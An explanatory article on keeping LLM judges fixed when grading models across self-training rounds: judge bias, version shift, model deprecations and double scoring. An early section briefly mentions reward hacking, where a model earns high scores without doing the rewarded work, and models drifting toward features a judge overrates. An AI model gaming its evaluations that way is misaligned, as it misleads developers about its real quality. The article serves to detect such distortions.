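# Fixed judge models and repeated human grading in evaluations across self-training rounds

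## What can change between two rounds of grading?

Self-training methods improve a language model with data the model itself helped to produce. In each round, a model generates training data, a filter selects part of it, and developers train the next version of the model on the selection. That version then generates the data for the following round. After each round, developers can give the new version a fixed list of questions and have a second language model grade the answers. A difference between two rounds' grades may come from the trained model or from the grading model. The two main safeguards against misreading the difference are keeping the grading model unchanged and having people grade a sample of each round's answers.

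### Why developers check every round

The steps of a round depend closely on one another in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which uses two copies of a model, a student and a teacher. The teacher writes the problems, filters out faulty ones and supplies the student's training targets. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and both copies carry over into the next round. The model that filters problems in round five therefore differs from the one that filtered them in round one.

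Repeated self-training can compound gains or faults. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) notes the long record of success with models that learn from their own predictions, but also describes model collapse, in which training on self-generated output degrades a model until it may forget the original data. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists other faults that may build up over the rounds: data drift, self-reinforcing errors, and reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing what the scores were meant to reward. A filter that comes from the same model may share its faults, which is a reason to test each version with something outside the training loop.

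A frozen set is a list of evaluation prompts that people wrote. Developers fix the list before the first round and give it to every later version of the model. The training problems would be a poor substitute because they are meant to change. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, the teacher writes a new set each round, and the method removes problems that duplicate earlier ones. A higher score on a new set could mean that the model is better or that the problems are easier, and a frozen set rules out the second explanation.

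Changes in a model's values may not show up in its scores on mathematics or factual recall, so they need this kind of test. "Values" here means the positions a model takes on questions about what is right or desirable. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured these positions during training. They began with 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, rephrased statements as questions, removed the purely factual ones, and sampled 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At every checkpoint, a saved state of the model in training, the model wrote five responses to each of the 550 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposed.

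The method detected large changes. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 0.15. These runs used ready-made datasets, not successive rounds of self-generated data, so they show that fixed questions can reveal a change in values but not how often self-training causes one.

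### The prompts are frozen, the responses are not

Only the questions stay the same from round to round. Each version of the model writes new responses, which nobody has graded. A person's grade for the round 1 response to a question about immigration may not apply to the round 2 response to the same question, so a person or a judge model has to grade all the new responses.

The grader is usually a judge, a language model that grades another model's responses against written criteria. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic case for using one. Open-ended questions mostly have no reference answer that a program could check, and human grading is slow and costly. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The practice has since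 become routine. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports safety tests, describes using language models to grade whether responses complied with the company's policies. The savings matter when tests are repeated. The 550 questions of Bhatia and colleagues yield 2,750 responses per checkpoint, and they kept the set to that size because grading more would have cost too much, even with GPT-4o.

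### Judge bias

A judge model will not grade exactly as people would. Judge bias is the average score the judge gives a set of responses minus the average score people would give the same set. If people would pass 80% of the responses and the judge passes 82%, the bias is +2 percentage points.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write this out for pass/fail grades. Let b be the share of responses that people would pass, p the share of those that the judge also passes, and q the share of the responses people would fail that the judge also fails. Then

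judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first product counts the bad responses the judge accepts, and the second counts the good ones it rejects. A judge can make many mistakes of both kinds and still have zero bias, because the two kinds cancel in the average.

A judge that usually agrees with people can therefore still give a biased average. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction, so with 90% agreement the average could be 10 points too high or too low. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and found 92% agreement. That is a good result, but we can't tell from a single figure whether the remaining errors went in the same direction at every checkpoint.

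Correlation has a similar weakness. In a test of essay-grading models, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports two judges that correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls to one judge made its scores steadier but no more accurate.

In the formula, bias depends on both the judge and the set of responses it grades. This matters for self-training because each round produces a different model, and Dorner and colleagues stress that bias can depend strongly on the model under evaluation.

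### Three terms in one difference

Suppose a developer grades round 1 with one judge and round 2 with a newer one. Write H₁ and H₂ for the average scores people would give to the responses of the two rounds, J₁ and J₂ for the old judge's averages on them, and N₂ for the new judge's average on the round 2 responses. The change that the developer sees is N₂ − J₁. Adding and subtracting J₂ gives

N₂ − J₁ = (J₂ − J₁) + (N₂ − J₂)

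The old judge's average is what people would give plus the judge's bias, so J₁ = H₁ + B₁ and J₂ = H₂ + B₂. Substituting these in the first bracket gives

N₂ − J₁ = (H₂ − H₁) + (B₂ − B₁) + (N₂ − J₂)

The first term is the real change in the responses, measured by the human standard. The middle term is the change in the old judge's bias between the old responses and the new ones. The last term is the version shift, the change in scores caused by replacing the judge while the responses stay the same.

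This is an identity, so it holds for any judge, but it assumes that people would apply the same standard in both rounds. Its terms also include random variation, because a model that samples its responses would write somewhat different ones on a second attempt. A pass rate of 80% on 500 independent prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

Version shift is the best documented of the possible distortions. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate when the judge model changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, confirm that scores can change while the responses stay fixed, and Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, find that a newer judge is not reliably stricter or more lenient. OpenAI cautions in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers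 should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A frozen set has 500 prompts, and each response either passes or fails.

| | Round 1 responses | Round 2 responses |
|---|---|---|
| People would pass | 80% (400) | 74% (370) |
| Old judge passes | 82% (410) | 81% (405) |
| New judge passes | not run | 85% (425) |

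A developer who grades round 1 with the old judge and round 2 with the new one sees a rise from 82% to 85%, an apparent gain of 3 points. By the human standard the responses became worse by 6 points. The old judge's bias grew from +2 to +7, which adds 5, and the new judge passes 4 points more than the old one on identical responses:

+3 = −6 + 5 + 4

The bias of an unchanged judge can grow, partly because the mix of responses it grades changes. Suppose that in round 1 the old judge passed 380 of the 400 good responses and 30 of the 100 bad ones, which makes 410 passes and 90% agreement with people. If its error rates stayed the same in round 2, it would pass 95% of 370 good responses and 30% of 130 bad ones, or about 78% of all responses. Its bias would rise from +2 to about +4 percentage points only because there are more bad responses for it to pass by mistake.

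The other 3 points require a change in the judge's error rates. For example, the judge might pass 352 of the 370 good responses and 53 of the 130 bad ones, which would raise the share of bad responses it accepts from 30% to 41%. This can happen when training moves the model towards features that the judge overrates, which may include length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Two of the judges they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Those judges are old, but any judge that favours long answers will overrate responses more each round if training keeps making them longer, even if the judge stays the same.

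### What pinning removes

A pinned judge keeps the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and answer-parsing code. The parsing code matters because it turns the judge's text into a score, so a new parser can change the score even when the text stays the same. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that when judges debate before deciding, nobody can attribute a shift in their decisions to the debate without logs of the parser and its fallback rules.

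If the judge in round 2 is the judge of round 1, then N₂ equals J₂ and the last term is zero. The other two remain. In the example the pinned judge reports a fall from 82% to 81%:

−1 = −6 + 5

The 1-point fall measured with the pinned judge is closer to the truth than a gain of 3 points, but most developers would read it as no change, since 1 point on 500 prompts is well within chance. The same scores could also come from a real fall of 1 point with a steady bias, or a real gain of 4 points with a bias that dropped by 5. Pinning removes the distortion caused by changing judges, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller error, because that distortion can cancel the other one. A stricter replacement judge that passed 76% in round 2 would by luck have shown the true fall of 6 points.

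### Three practices called re-grading

Developers who want to know more can grade something again, but "re-grading" covers three practices that answer different questions.

One check is to have the judge re-score anchor pairs, which are stored prompts with old responses and their human grades. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds a monitoring method on this. The stored responses never change, so any change in their scores beyond chance must come from the judge, not the trained model. For a pinned judge, the check confirms that the judge is still the same. It cannot show how the judge treats responses produced after the anchors were stored. In the example, the old judge would go on passing 82% of its round 1 anchors while its bias on the current responses rose from +2 to +7. A shift on the anchors may also differ in size from the shift on current responses. For one of the three model families that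 Zhang and Yang tested, the shift was much smaller on a broader pool than on the anchors.

Another practice is to have people grade the current round's responses to a gold subset, which is a sample of the frozen prompts. Doing this in both rounds gives a direct estimate of the real change, here the fall from 80% to 74%. Comparing the human grades with the judge's grades for the same responses also gives an estimate of the judge's bias in each round, which statistical formulas can use to correct the judge's average on the full set. If the judge has changed between rounds, the developer can measure the combined distortion this way but not its parts. The developer would find a bias of +2 points for the old judge in round 1 and +11 for the new judge in round 2, a rise of 9 points. To split that rise into its parts of 5 and 4 points, the developer needs double scoring, in which the old and new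 judges grade the same responses, with no further human work.

People can also grade old responses again. This tests the assumption behind the three terms, that the human standard stayed the same, but does not measure the terms themselves. If the graders in round 2 fail responses that they passed in round 1, some of the apparent 6-point fall may be due to stricter grading rather than a change in the model.

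| Check | Real change in responses | Change in the old judge's bias | Version shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge re-scores anchor pairs | No | No | Yes, on the old responses |
| People grade fresh responses in both rounds | Yes | Yes, if the old judge grades both rounds | Only mixed with the change in bias, unless both judges grade the same responses |
| People grade old responses again | No, but shows whether the human standard moved | No | No |
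| Old and new judge grade the same responses | No | No | Yes, on those responses |

Human grades show a change only if there are grades for an earlier round to compare them with. A developer who first hires graders in round 2 learns that people pass 74% of the responses, but not that they would have passed 80% in round 1. If the developer stores every round's responses, people can still grade the round 1 responses later, preferably mixed with the round 2 responses so that the graders do not know which version of the model wrote each one.

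## How long can a judge be kept fixed?

A developer who holds a copy of a judge's weights can keep it fixed indefinitely. Many developers instead call a judge through an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's computers, so the provider decides how long the model stays available. Versions withdrawn in 2025 and 2026 mostly lasted one to two years, though a few lasted only weeks or months.

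### What has to stay the same

A score depends on every step between the response and the number in the results file, so the judge counts as fixed only if all of those steps stay constant.

| Part | How it can change unnoticed | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider points the same model name at a new version | Keep a downloaded copy |
| Prompt and rubric (the written criteria) | Someone edits a shared template | Save the full text with each round's scores |
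| Sampling settings | The provider changes a default or stops accepting a setting | Set them explicitly where possible, and log them |
| Parser | A code update reads the same text differently | Record the exact version of the code |
| Handling of failed outputs | A library starts retrying errors, or a script drops them | Write the rule down and count failures each round |

Even an edit that keeps the prompt's meaning can change a judge's scores. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt of a Mistral judge, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The same rewording had no effect on the previous version of that judge, so an edit that was harmless with one version may not be harmless with the next.

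Keeping the only copy of a prompt on a provider's platform is also risky. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down the reusable prompts developers had stored with it, its Evals product, and the graders built there.

Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Low temperatures make the output more repeatable. Developers are losing control of these settings. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects all three with an error. Developers who use a judge model without these controls get the provider's settings and may not learn when those settings change.

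Judge outputs that the parser cannot read are easy to overlook. Suppose a judge grades 500 responses, passes 410, and returns 20 unreadable outputs. If the developer counts those 20 as fails, the pass rate is 82%. If a script drops them, the pass rate is 410 out of 480, or about 85%. Switching from counting them to dropping them between rounds would look like a gain of about 3 points.

Zhang and Yang's set-up is a good example of pinning. They fixed the weights and decoding settings, locked prompts and code before each stage of grading, and counted parsing failures. When one judge started giving nearly every research proposal the same score, they could rule out a parsing fault because none of the 252 outputs in that check had failed to parse.

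### Aliases, snapshots and downloaded weights

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at different versions over time. Google pointed the alias `gemini-flash-latest` at one model in January 2026 and at another in May. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, Google emails two weeks' notice before such a move if it is a breaking change. That normally means a change that stops existing code from working, so the notice may not cover a new version that still runs but judges more leniently.

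A snapshot is one particular version, often with a date in its name. Snapshots are much safer than aliases, but the two can look alike. Google Cloud listed `gemini-2.5-pro` both as a stable version and as the alias that pointed to it.

Even a dated name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. In May 2025 Google released a newer preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the older name, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to it. Seven weeks later it redirected both names to the stable release. Google did something similar in 2026 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was not a preview. It released the model on 13 August and by 8 October was routing all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

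Redirects are worse than shutdowns for anyone comparing rounds. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error, and the evaluation stops until someone chooses a new judge. After a redirect, the evaluation keeps running, but the scores come from a different model. Some APIs return the name of the model that answered, and developers should store it with every score.

Downloaded weights avoid both problems. Two teams can check that they have the same weights by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from the files. In practice, any change to a file changes its hash. Nobody outside the provider can make this check on a hosted snapshot. The hash does not cover the software that runs the model or the numerical precision of its calculations, so a careful developer records those too, since either can alter some outputs slightly.

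### Retirement policies

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google lists the earliest date each model might be shut down in *Gemini deprecations* and promises advance notice of the exact date, but doesn't specify a minimum notice period.

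The table shows how long some recent models lasted, counting from the release date or the date in the model's name.

| Model | Provider | From | Withdrawal | Life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
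| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months | Over 3 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | November 2025 | March 2026 | Under 4 months | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | August 2026 | October 2026 (redirected) | 8 weeks | None in the release notes |

Published schedules are only a rough guide. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for generally available models. Google changed its plans for Gemini 2.5 Pro several times within half a year. In June 2026 it gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date, in August it removed that date, and in September it wrote that it would serve the 2.5 models "until further notice". On 2 November it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's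 *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

These lists include several models that researchers have used as judges. Zheng and colleagues tested Claude-v1 as a judge in 2023, and Anthropic retired the Claude 1 models on 6 November 2024. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the stances in their study of values. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the first GPT-4o snapshot will shut down on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI later scheduled the other two for 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat those classifications with the same judge through the standard API.

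Researchers can sometimes keep using a judge model past its retirement date. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who need a model after its shutdown. Amazon's cloud service and one of Google's set their own retirement dates for Claude models, which can differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point. It acknowledges that, for now, retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies.

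### Is a year long enough?

How long a judge can be kept fixed depends on the pace of the rounds. A research experiment with a few rounds on a small model may be over in days or weeks, well within the life of most snapshots. A developer who runs one round a month would get about 12 rounds from a snapshot that lasts a year if the first round coincides with the snapshot's release, but only about three if the snapshot is already nine months old.

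Notice periods matter for the same reason. At one round a month, Anthropic's 60 days' notice leaves time for two more rounds with the old judge, and OpenAI's six months leaves time for six. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which could pass between two rounds.

The time left before a snapshot is retired therefore matters when choosing a judge. For a long programme, a recent stable release is usually safer than an older model, even if the older model has a longer record of checks against human grades. A programme that will run for more than a year should either use downloaded weights or plan for at least one change of judge.

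### What public benchmarks did

Maintainers of public benchmarks face this problem too, because their scores have to stay comparable for years. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, began in 2023 with GPT-4 as its judge. Its second version switched to GPT-4 Turbo and also changed the baseline model, whose answers the judge compares with those of each model being tested. The maintainers had kept the leaderboard models' answers, so they could rescore old entries with the new judge rather than mix two scales in one table.

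Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from chatbot users, started with the same November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Its second version, in 2025, introduced new questions and used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Because both the questions and the judges changed, the new scores form a separate series, and re-scoring the old answers would not connect the two.

All of these judges are now on retirement lists. OpenAI gives two shutdown dates for the GPT-4 Turbo preview, 26 March and 23 October 2026. The retirement of GPT-4.1 also affects HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, which uses that model as its grader. Anyone who runs HealthBench after January 2027 will need dedicated capacity or a different grader, and results from a different grader will not be directly comparable with the published ones.

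### The case for pinning, and its costs

The main argument for pinning the judge to one version is that differences between versions then can't affect comparisons between rounds. This can matter more than the judge's quality. A newer judge may agree with people more often, but its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones because they start from a different level.

Pinning is also cheap. When Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, it cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At those prices, a round of 500 gradings costs about $1.50 if each grading takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. Long responses and judges that reason at length before grading would raise the cost, but it would usually still be far less than paying people to grade the whole set.

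The other advantage is that an outside team can use the hash, the prompt and the code to run the same judge on the same responses and look for mistakes. With a hosted snapshot, this is possible only until its shutdown date.

Keeping an open-weight judge takes more effort. The judges that Zhang and Yang tested had between 24 and 31 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion needs 54 gigabytes of memory for these alone, which is more than ordinary desktop graphics cards hold. A developer can rent a larger machine for only the hours that grading takes. The software may be more trouble, since new versions can drop support for old models, so the developer should save a working copy of the whole set-up.

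Keeping the judge fixed can also lower the quality of the grading. The best judge available may not have public weights, and a judge chosen in the first round keeps its errors while the responses it grades change.

### Why to store every response

The easiest precaution is for a developer to save the response to each prompt, along with the version of the model that wrote it, the judge's full output, the score and any error. At about 4,000 characters each, 500 responses take up 2 megabytes per round.

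If the judge is no longer available, its replacement can grade the stored responses from every earlier round, which puts the whole series on one scale. Regrading ten rounds at the price above would cost about $15. Storing the judge's full outputs is also useful, because a developer who finds a fault in the parser can fix it and recompute the old scores without running the judge again.

Saving only the trained models is a poor substitute for saving their responses, because an old version given the same prompts will usually write different responses, which have no human grades. Data from a retired hosted model is even harder to recover. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked others for archived outputs and logs from a GPT-3.5 snapshot.

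A new judge can grade stored responses from old rounds, but double scoring also requires the old judge's scores on the same responses. If those scores weren't stored, the developer has to run the old judge, which is impossible once it is retired. The developer therefore has to score the newest responses with the old judge during the notice period before shutdown.

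## What does replacing the judge do to the scores?

A new judge can shift every score by the same amount, rank the responses differently, or give nearly all of them the same score. All three can change the average by the same amount, so the average alone does not show which one happened. Zhang and Yang tested several replacements on the same texts and found that a newer version of a judge could be stricter, more lenient, or almost useless.

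### Three ways a judge can change

The scores below are invented. An old judge grades four responses from 0 to 10, and three possible replacements grade the same four.

| Response | Old judge | New judge, moved origin | New judge, changed order | New judge, lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

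Each replacement raises the average by 1 point. The judge with the moved origin scores every response 1 point higher, so a developer can subtract 1 to recover the old scores. Subtracting 1 also restores the average for the judge with the changed order, but response A then has a 7 instead of a 3, and C has a 3 instead of a 6. For the judge with lost resolution, subtracting 1 gives every response a 5, which matches the old average but doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

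Zhang and Yang describe all three failures with one formula, which treats a judge as a measurement function:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here x is the text and z(x) lists the judge's assessments of it on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant, and g turns the weighted total into a score. Changing b shifts the zero point of the scale. If the weights change relative to one another, some texts swap places in the ranking. If g becomes nearly flat, very different totals produce the same score. Nobody can observe z or w directly, so the formula helps classify a change but can't be used to identify which criterion the new judge weighs differently.

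### What happened in three replacements

Zhang and Yang used old and new versions of three open-weight judges to grade 348 research proposals. The proposals came from machine learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026, and human reviewers had already scored their soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Most of the wider results come from a separate pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral.

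The table gives shifts in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. Kendall's τ measures rank agreement. It is 1 if two judges put every pair of proposals in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
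| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, within chance | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Separation of clean from flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Change in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen is the mildest case. The new version was more lenient than the old one by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and it was better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones.

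Gemma's average score shifted only slightly between versions because two large changes mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Many proposals also changed rank. The change was probably an improvement, since the new version's scores followed the reviewers' soundness scores more closely than any other judge's in the test.

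The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so the tie-breaking rule must have picked at least three-quarters of the judge's top 30%. The judge could still assess the proposals and failed only at turning its assessments into scores. Its written reasons were specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found slightly more in flawed proposals (8.75 on average) than in clean ones (8.0), which the old version had not done. A developer who looked at the average score would have seen a more lenient judge and might have corrected for it, but that would not have separated the tied proposals.

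Some of the turnover in the top 30% is due to chance, because these judges sample their output and score a text slightly differently each time. When Zhang and Yang ran the same judges over the pool again, 38% of the old Mistral judge's selection changed. Beyond this noise, replacing the old version of a judge with the new one added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Total turnover was 34% to 52% in this analysis and 37% to 59% in the main results, so the exact figures depend on the calculation.

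If newer judges score differently because they have more subject knowledge, giving the old and new versions the same background facts should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma. Adding the facts to the prompt narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, which did not make the versions interchangeable, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much.

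### Newer versions are not reliably stricter or better

Zhang and Yang ran the same test on two pairs of hosted judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, averaging 5.25 on the anchors against 5.96, a shift of 0.45 SD. On the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD. With a pass mark of 6, the two judges disagreed on a third of the pool, although GPT-5.5 still separated clean from flawed proposals well. DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than the less capable v4-flash, by 0.42 SD on the same anchors.

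Successive versions within one model family can shift scores in opposite directions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 977 Brazilian school essays an average of 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 had, on a 1,000-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 then graded them an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Of the other three version changes tested, two lowered the average and one raised it, by between 19 and 125 points.

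A new version may not be more accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges. They used four datasets with human judgments, including three in which the judge picks the better of two answers. On those three, they tested the change in accuracy from each size or release to the next, for a total of 18 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

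Better judges still showed position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, but less of it. Yang and colleagues measured this bias by swapping the two answers and counting how often the verdict changed. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release was at the top of that range, so upgrading within the family had not reduced the bias.

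Two judges can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes on different responses, so these accuracy results don't show that switching between MiniMax releases is harmless.

Replacing one judge with a panel also changes the measurement, and it may bring little benefit. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from repeated runs of the same judge. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a vote of five raised accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Debates between judges produced much larger gains, up to 31.7 points. These gains are uncertain because the code counted every unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

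### Why a single rescaling repairs only the average

A conversion formula, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, can correct for the shift in scores between judge versions. It works if the new judge gives each criterion the same weight as the old one did.

Suppose the old judge's score is 2 × soundness + novelty, and the new judge's is soundness + 2 × novelty. One proposal has soundness 6 and novelty 3, and another has 5 for both. The old judge gives both proposals 15, while the new judge gives them 12 and 15. A conversion formula that uses only the old score would give both proposals the same new score, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

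Zhang and Yang prove the general case. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, an increasing formula can convert every old score into the new one. If they are not a multiple of the old ones, and the texts vary enough, some pairs of texts change order, so no increasing formula can convert the scores.

Their data support this, with one reservation. Fitting a straight line from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors made the average gap larger for both Qwen and Gemma. This was partly because the old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to fit a slope. When they fitted the line on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals instead, it typically removed about 80% of Qwen's average gap, but only about 25% of Gemma's, even with 80 proposals.

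The line, fitted on the whole pool, barely reduced the spread of the gaps between individual proposals' old and new scores. The standard deviation fell from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Qwen's gaps were mostly noise, which no formula could have removed. Their reliability (1 means perfectly repeatable) was 0.25, compared with 0.81 for Gemma. The evidence for a lasting change in the proposals' order is therefore much stronger for Gemma.

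Order matters even to a developer who compares only the averages of successive rounds, if the responses improve or get worse. Suppose training turned a weak response into a strong one, and the judges differed as the two Gemma versions did. The new judge would score the weak response 0.80 SD lower than the old judge and the strong one 0.43 SD higher, so the gain would be about 1.2 SD larger under the new judge. A correction fitted on early responses would fail on later ones.

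### An audit before the new judge is used

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before relying on its grades. The audit takes about 200 gradings and consists of three checks in a fixed order, since each failure needs a different remedy.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | Over half of its scores are the same, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold the new judge |
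| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree about more than 10% of pass decisions | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

The check for repeated scores is the more dependable sign of lost resolution. For Mistral, 93% of scores were identical, which was clear evidence of the problem, but its separation of 0.24 was so close to the limit that it triggered the warning only about half the time when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors. Zhang and Yang also found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked normally, provided the set included both clean and flawed proposals.

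The audit's main weakness is that Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after they had some of the data. They checked that moderately different values would have led to the same actions, but only on three replacements. The GPT and DeepSeek pairs are a fairer test because the thresholds were fixed by then. The audit found no loss of resolution for either pair and recommended calibration for both. For GPT, calibrating on the anchors cut disagreement about pass decisions on the pool from 33% to 19%, a useful improvement that still leaves many decisions different. Nobody tested the DeepSeek recommendation on the pool.

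The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also fails the order test. The two versions had a rank agreement of 0.85 on the anchors, while repeated runs of the same version agreed at 0.89 and 0.92, so the rule in the table requires rescoring. Zhang and Yang chose calibration because they applied only the separation and pass-decision thresholds to the hosted pairs. Qwen, their example of a moved origin, fails the order test too. Taken literally, the audit's rule requires rescoring for every working judge on which they measured repeat agreement, so developers should treat rescoring as the normal course and calibration as a fallback.

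The audit also gives a poor estimate of a shift's size. The anchors overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for the GPT pair.

### How far this applies to questions about values

Experts can agree that a research proposal has a flaw, whereas graders of a response about values, such as one on immigration or abortion, may disagree about what the criteria require. Zhang and Yang's results also changed with the subject. On 48 pieces of Python code, half with a planted bug, the Mistral pair worked normally. The new version was 0.79 SD more lenient, but no single score accounted for more than 31% of its grades. Qwen, which had shifted clearly on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. An audit on proposals is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will grade responses about values, and a developer needs anchors from the frozen set itself.

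Safety tests are somewhat closer, because they also check whether a response follows a policy. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic methods for judging whether an attack has drawn a harmful response from a Llama model. On the same 1,040 responses, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight methods agreed on 928 of the responses, so the whole difference came from the other 112. The rate also depended on the pass mark. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The eight methods include keyword matching and small classifiers, so they differ more than two versions of one judge would. Still, if a test counts rare failures, a new judge that scores a few borderline responses differently can double or halve the result.

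### Double scoring for a planned replacement

While the old judge is still available, a developer can double-score the responses with both judges as follows.

1. Fix the new judge's version, prompt, settings and parser, then run it on anchor pairs from the frozen set. If most of its scores are identical, try another judge or another prompt.
2. Have both judges grade all of the current round's responses.
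3. Have the new judge grade the stored responses from earlier rounds, for which the old judge's scores are already on file.
4. Have each judge grade a sample twice, which shows how much its scores vary without any replacement.
5. Compare the two judges response by response, separately for each round, and report both series over the rounds where they overlap.

Choosing a replacement judge from the same family may limit the disruption, though the Gemma and Mistral results show that it doesn't always. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families, between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed.

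Double scoring can detect a shift with fairly few responses because both judges score the same texts, so differences in difficulty cancel out. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, grading 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. A developer who cares about changes of 1 or 2 percentage points should therefore double-score the whole frozen set.

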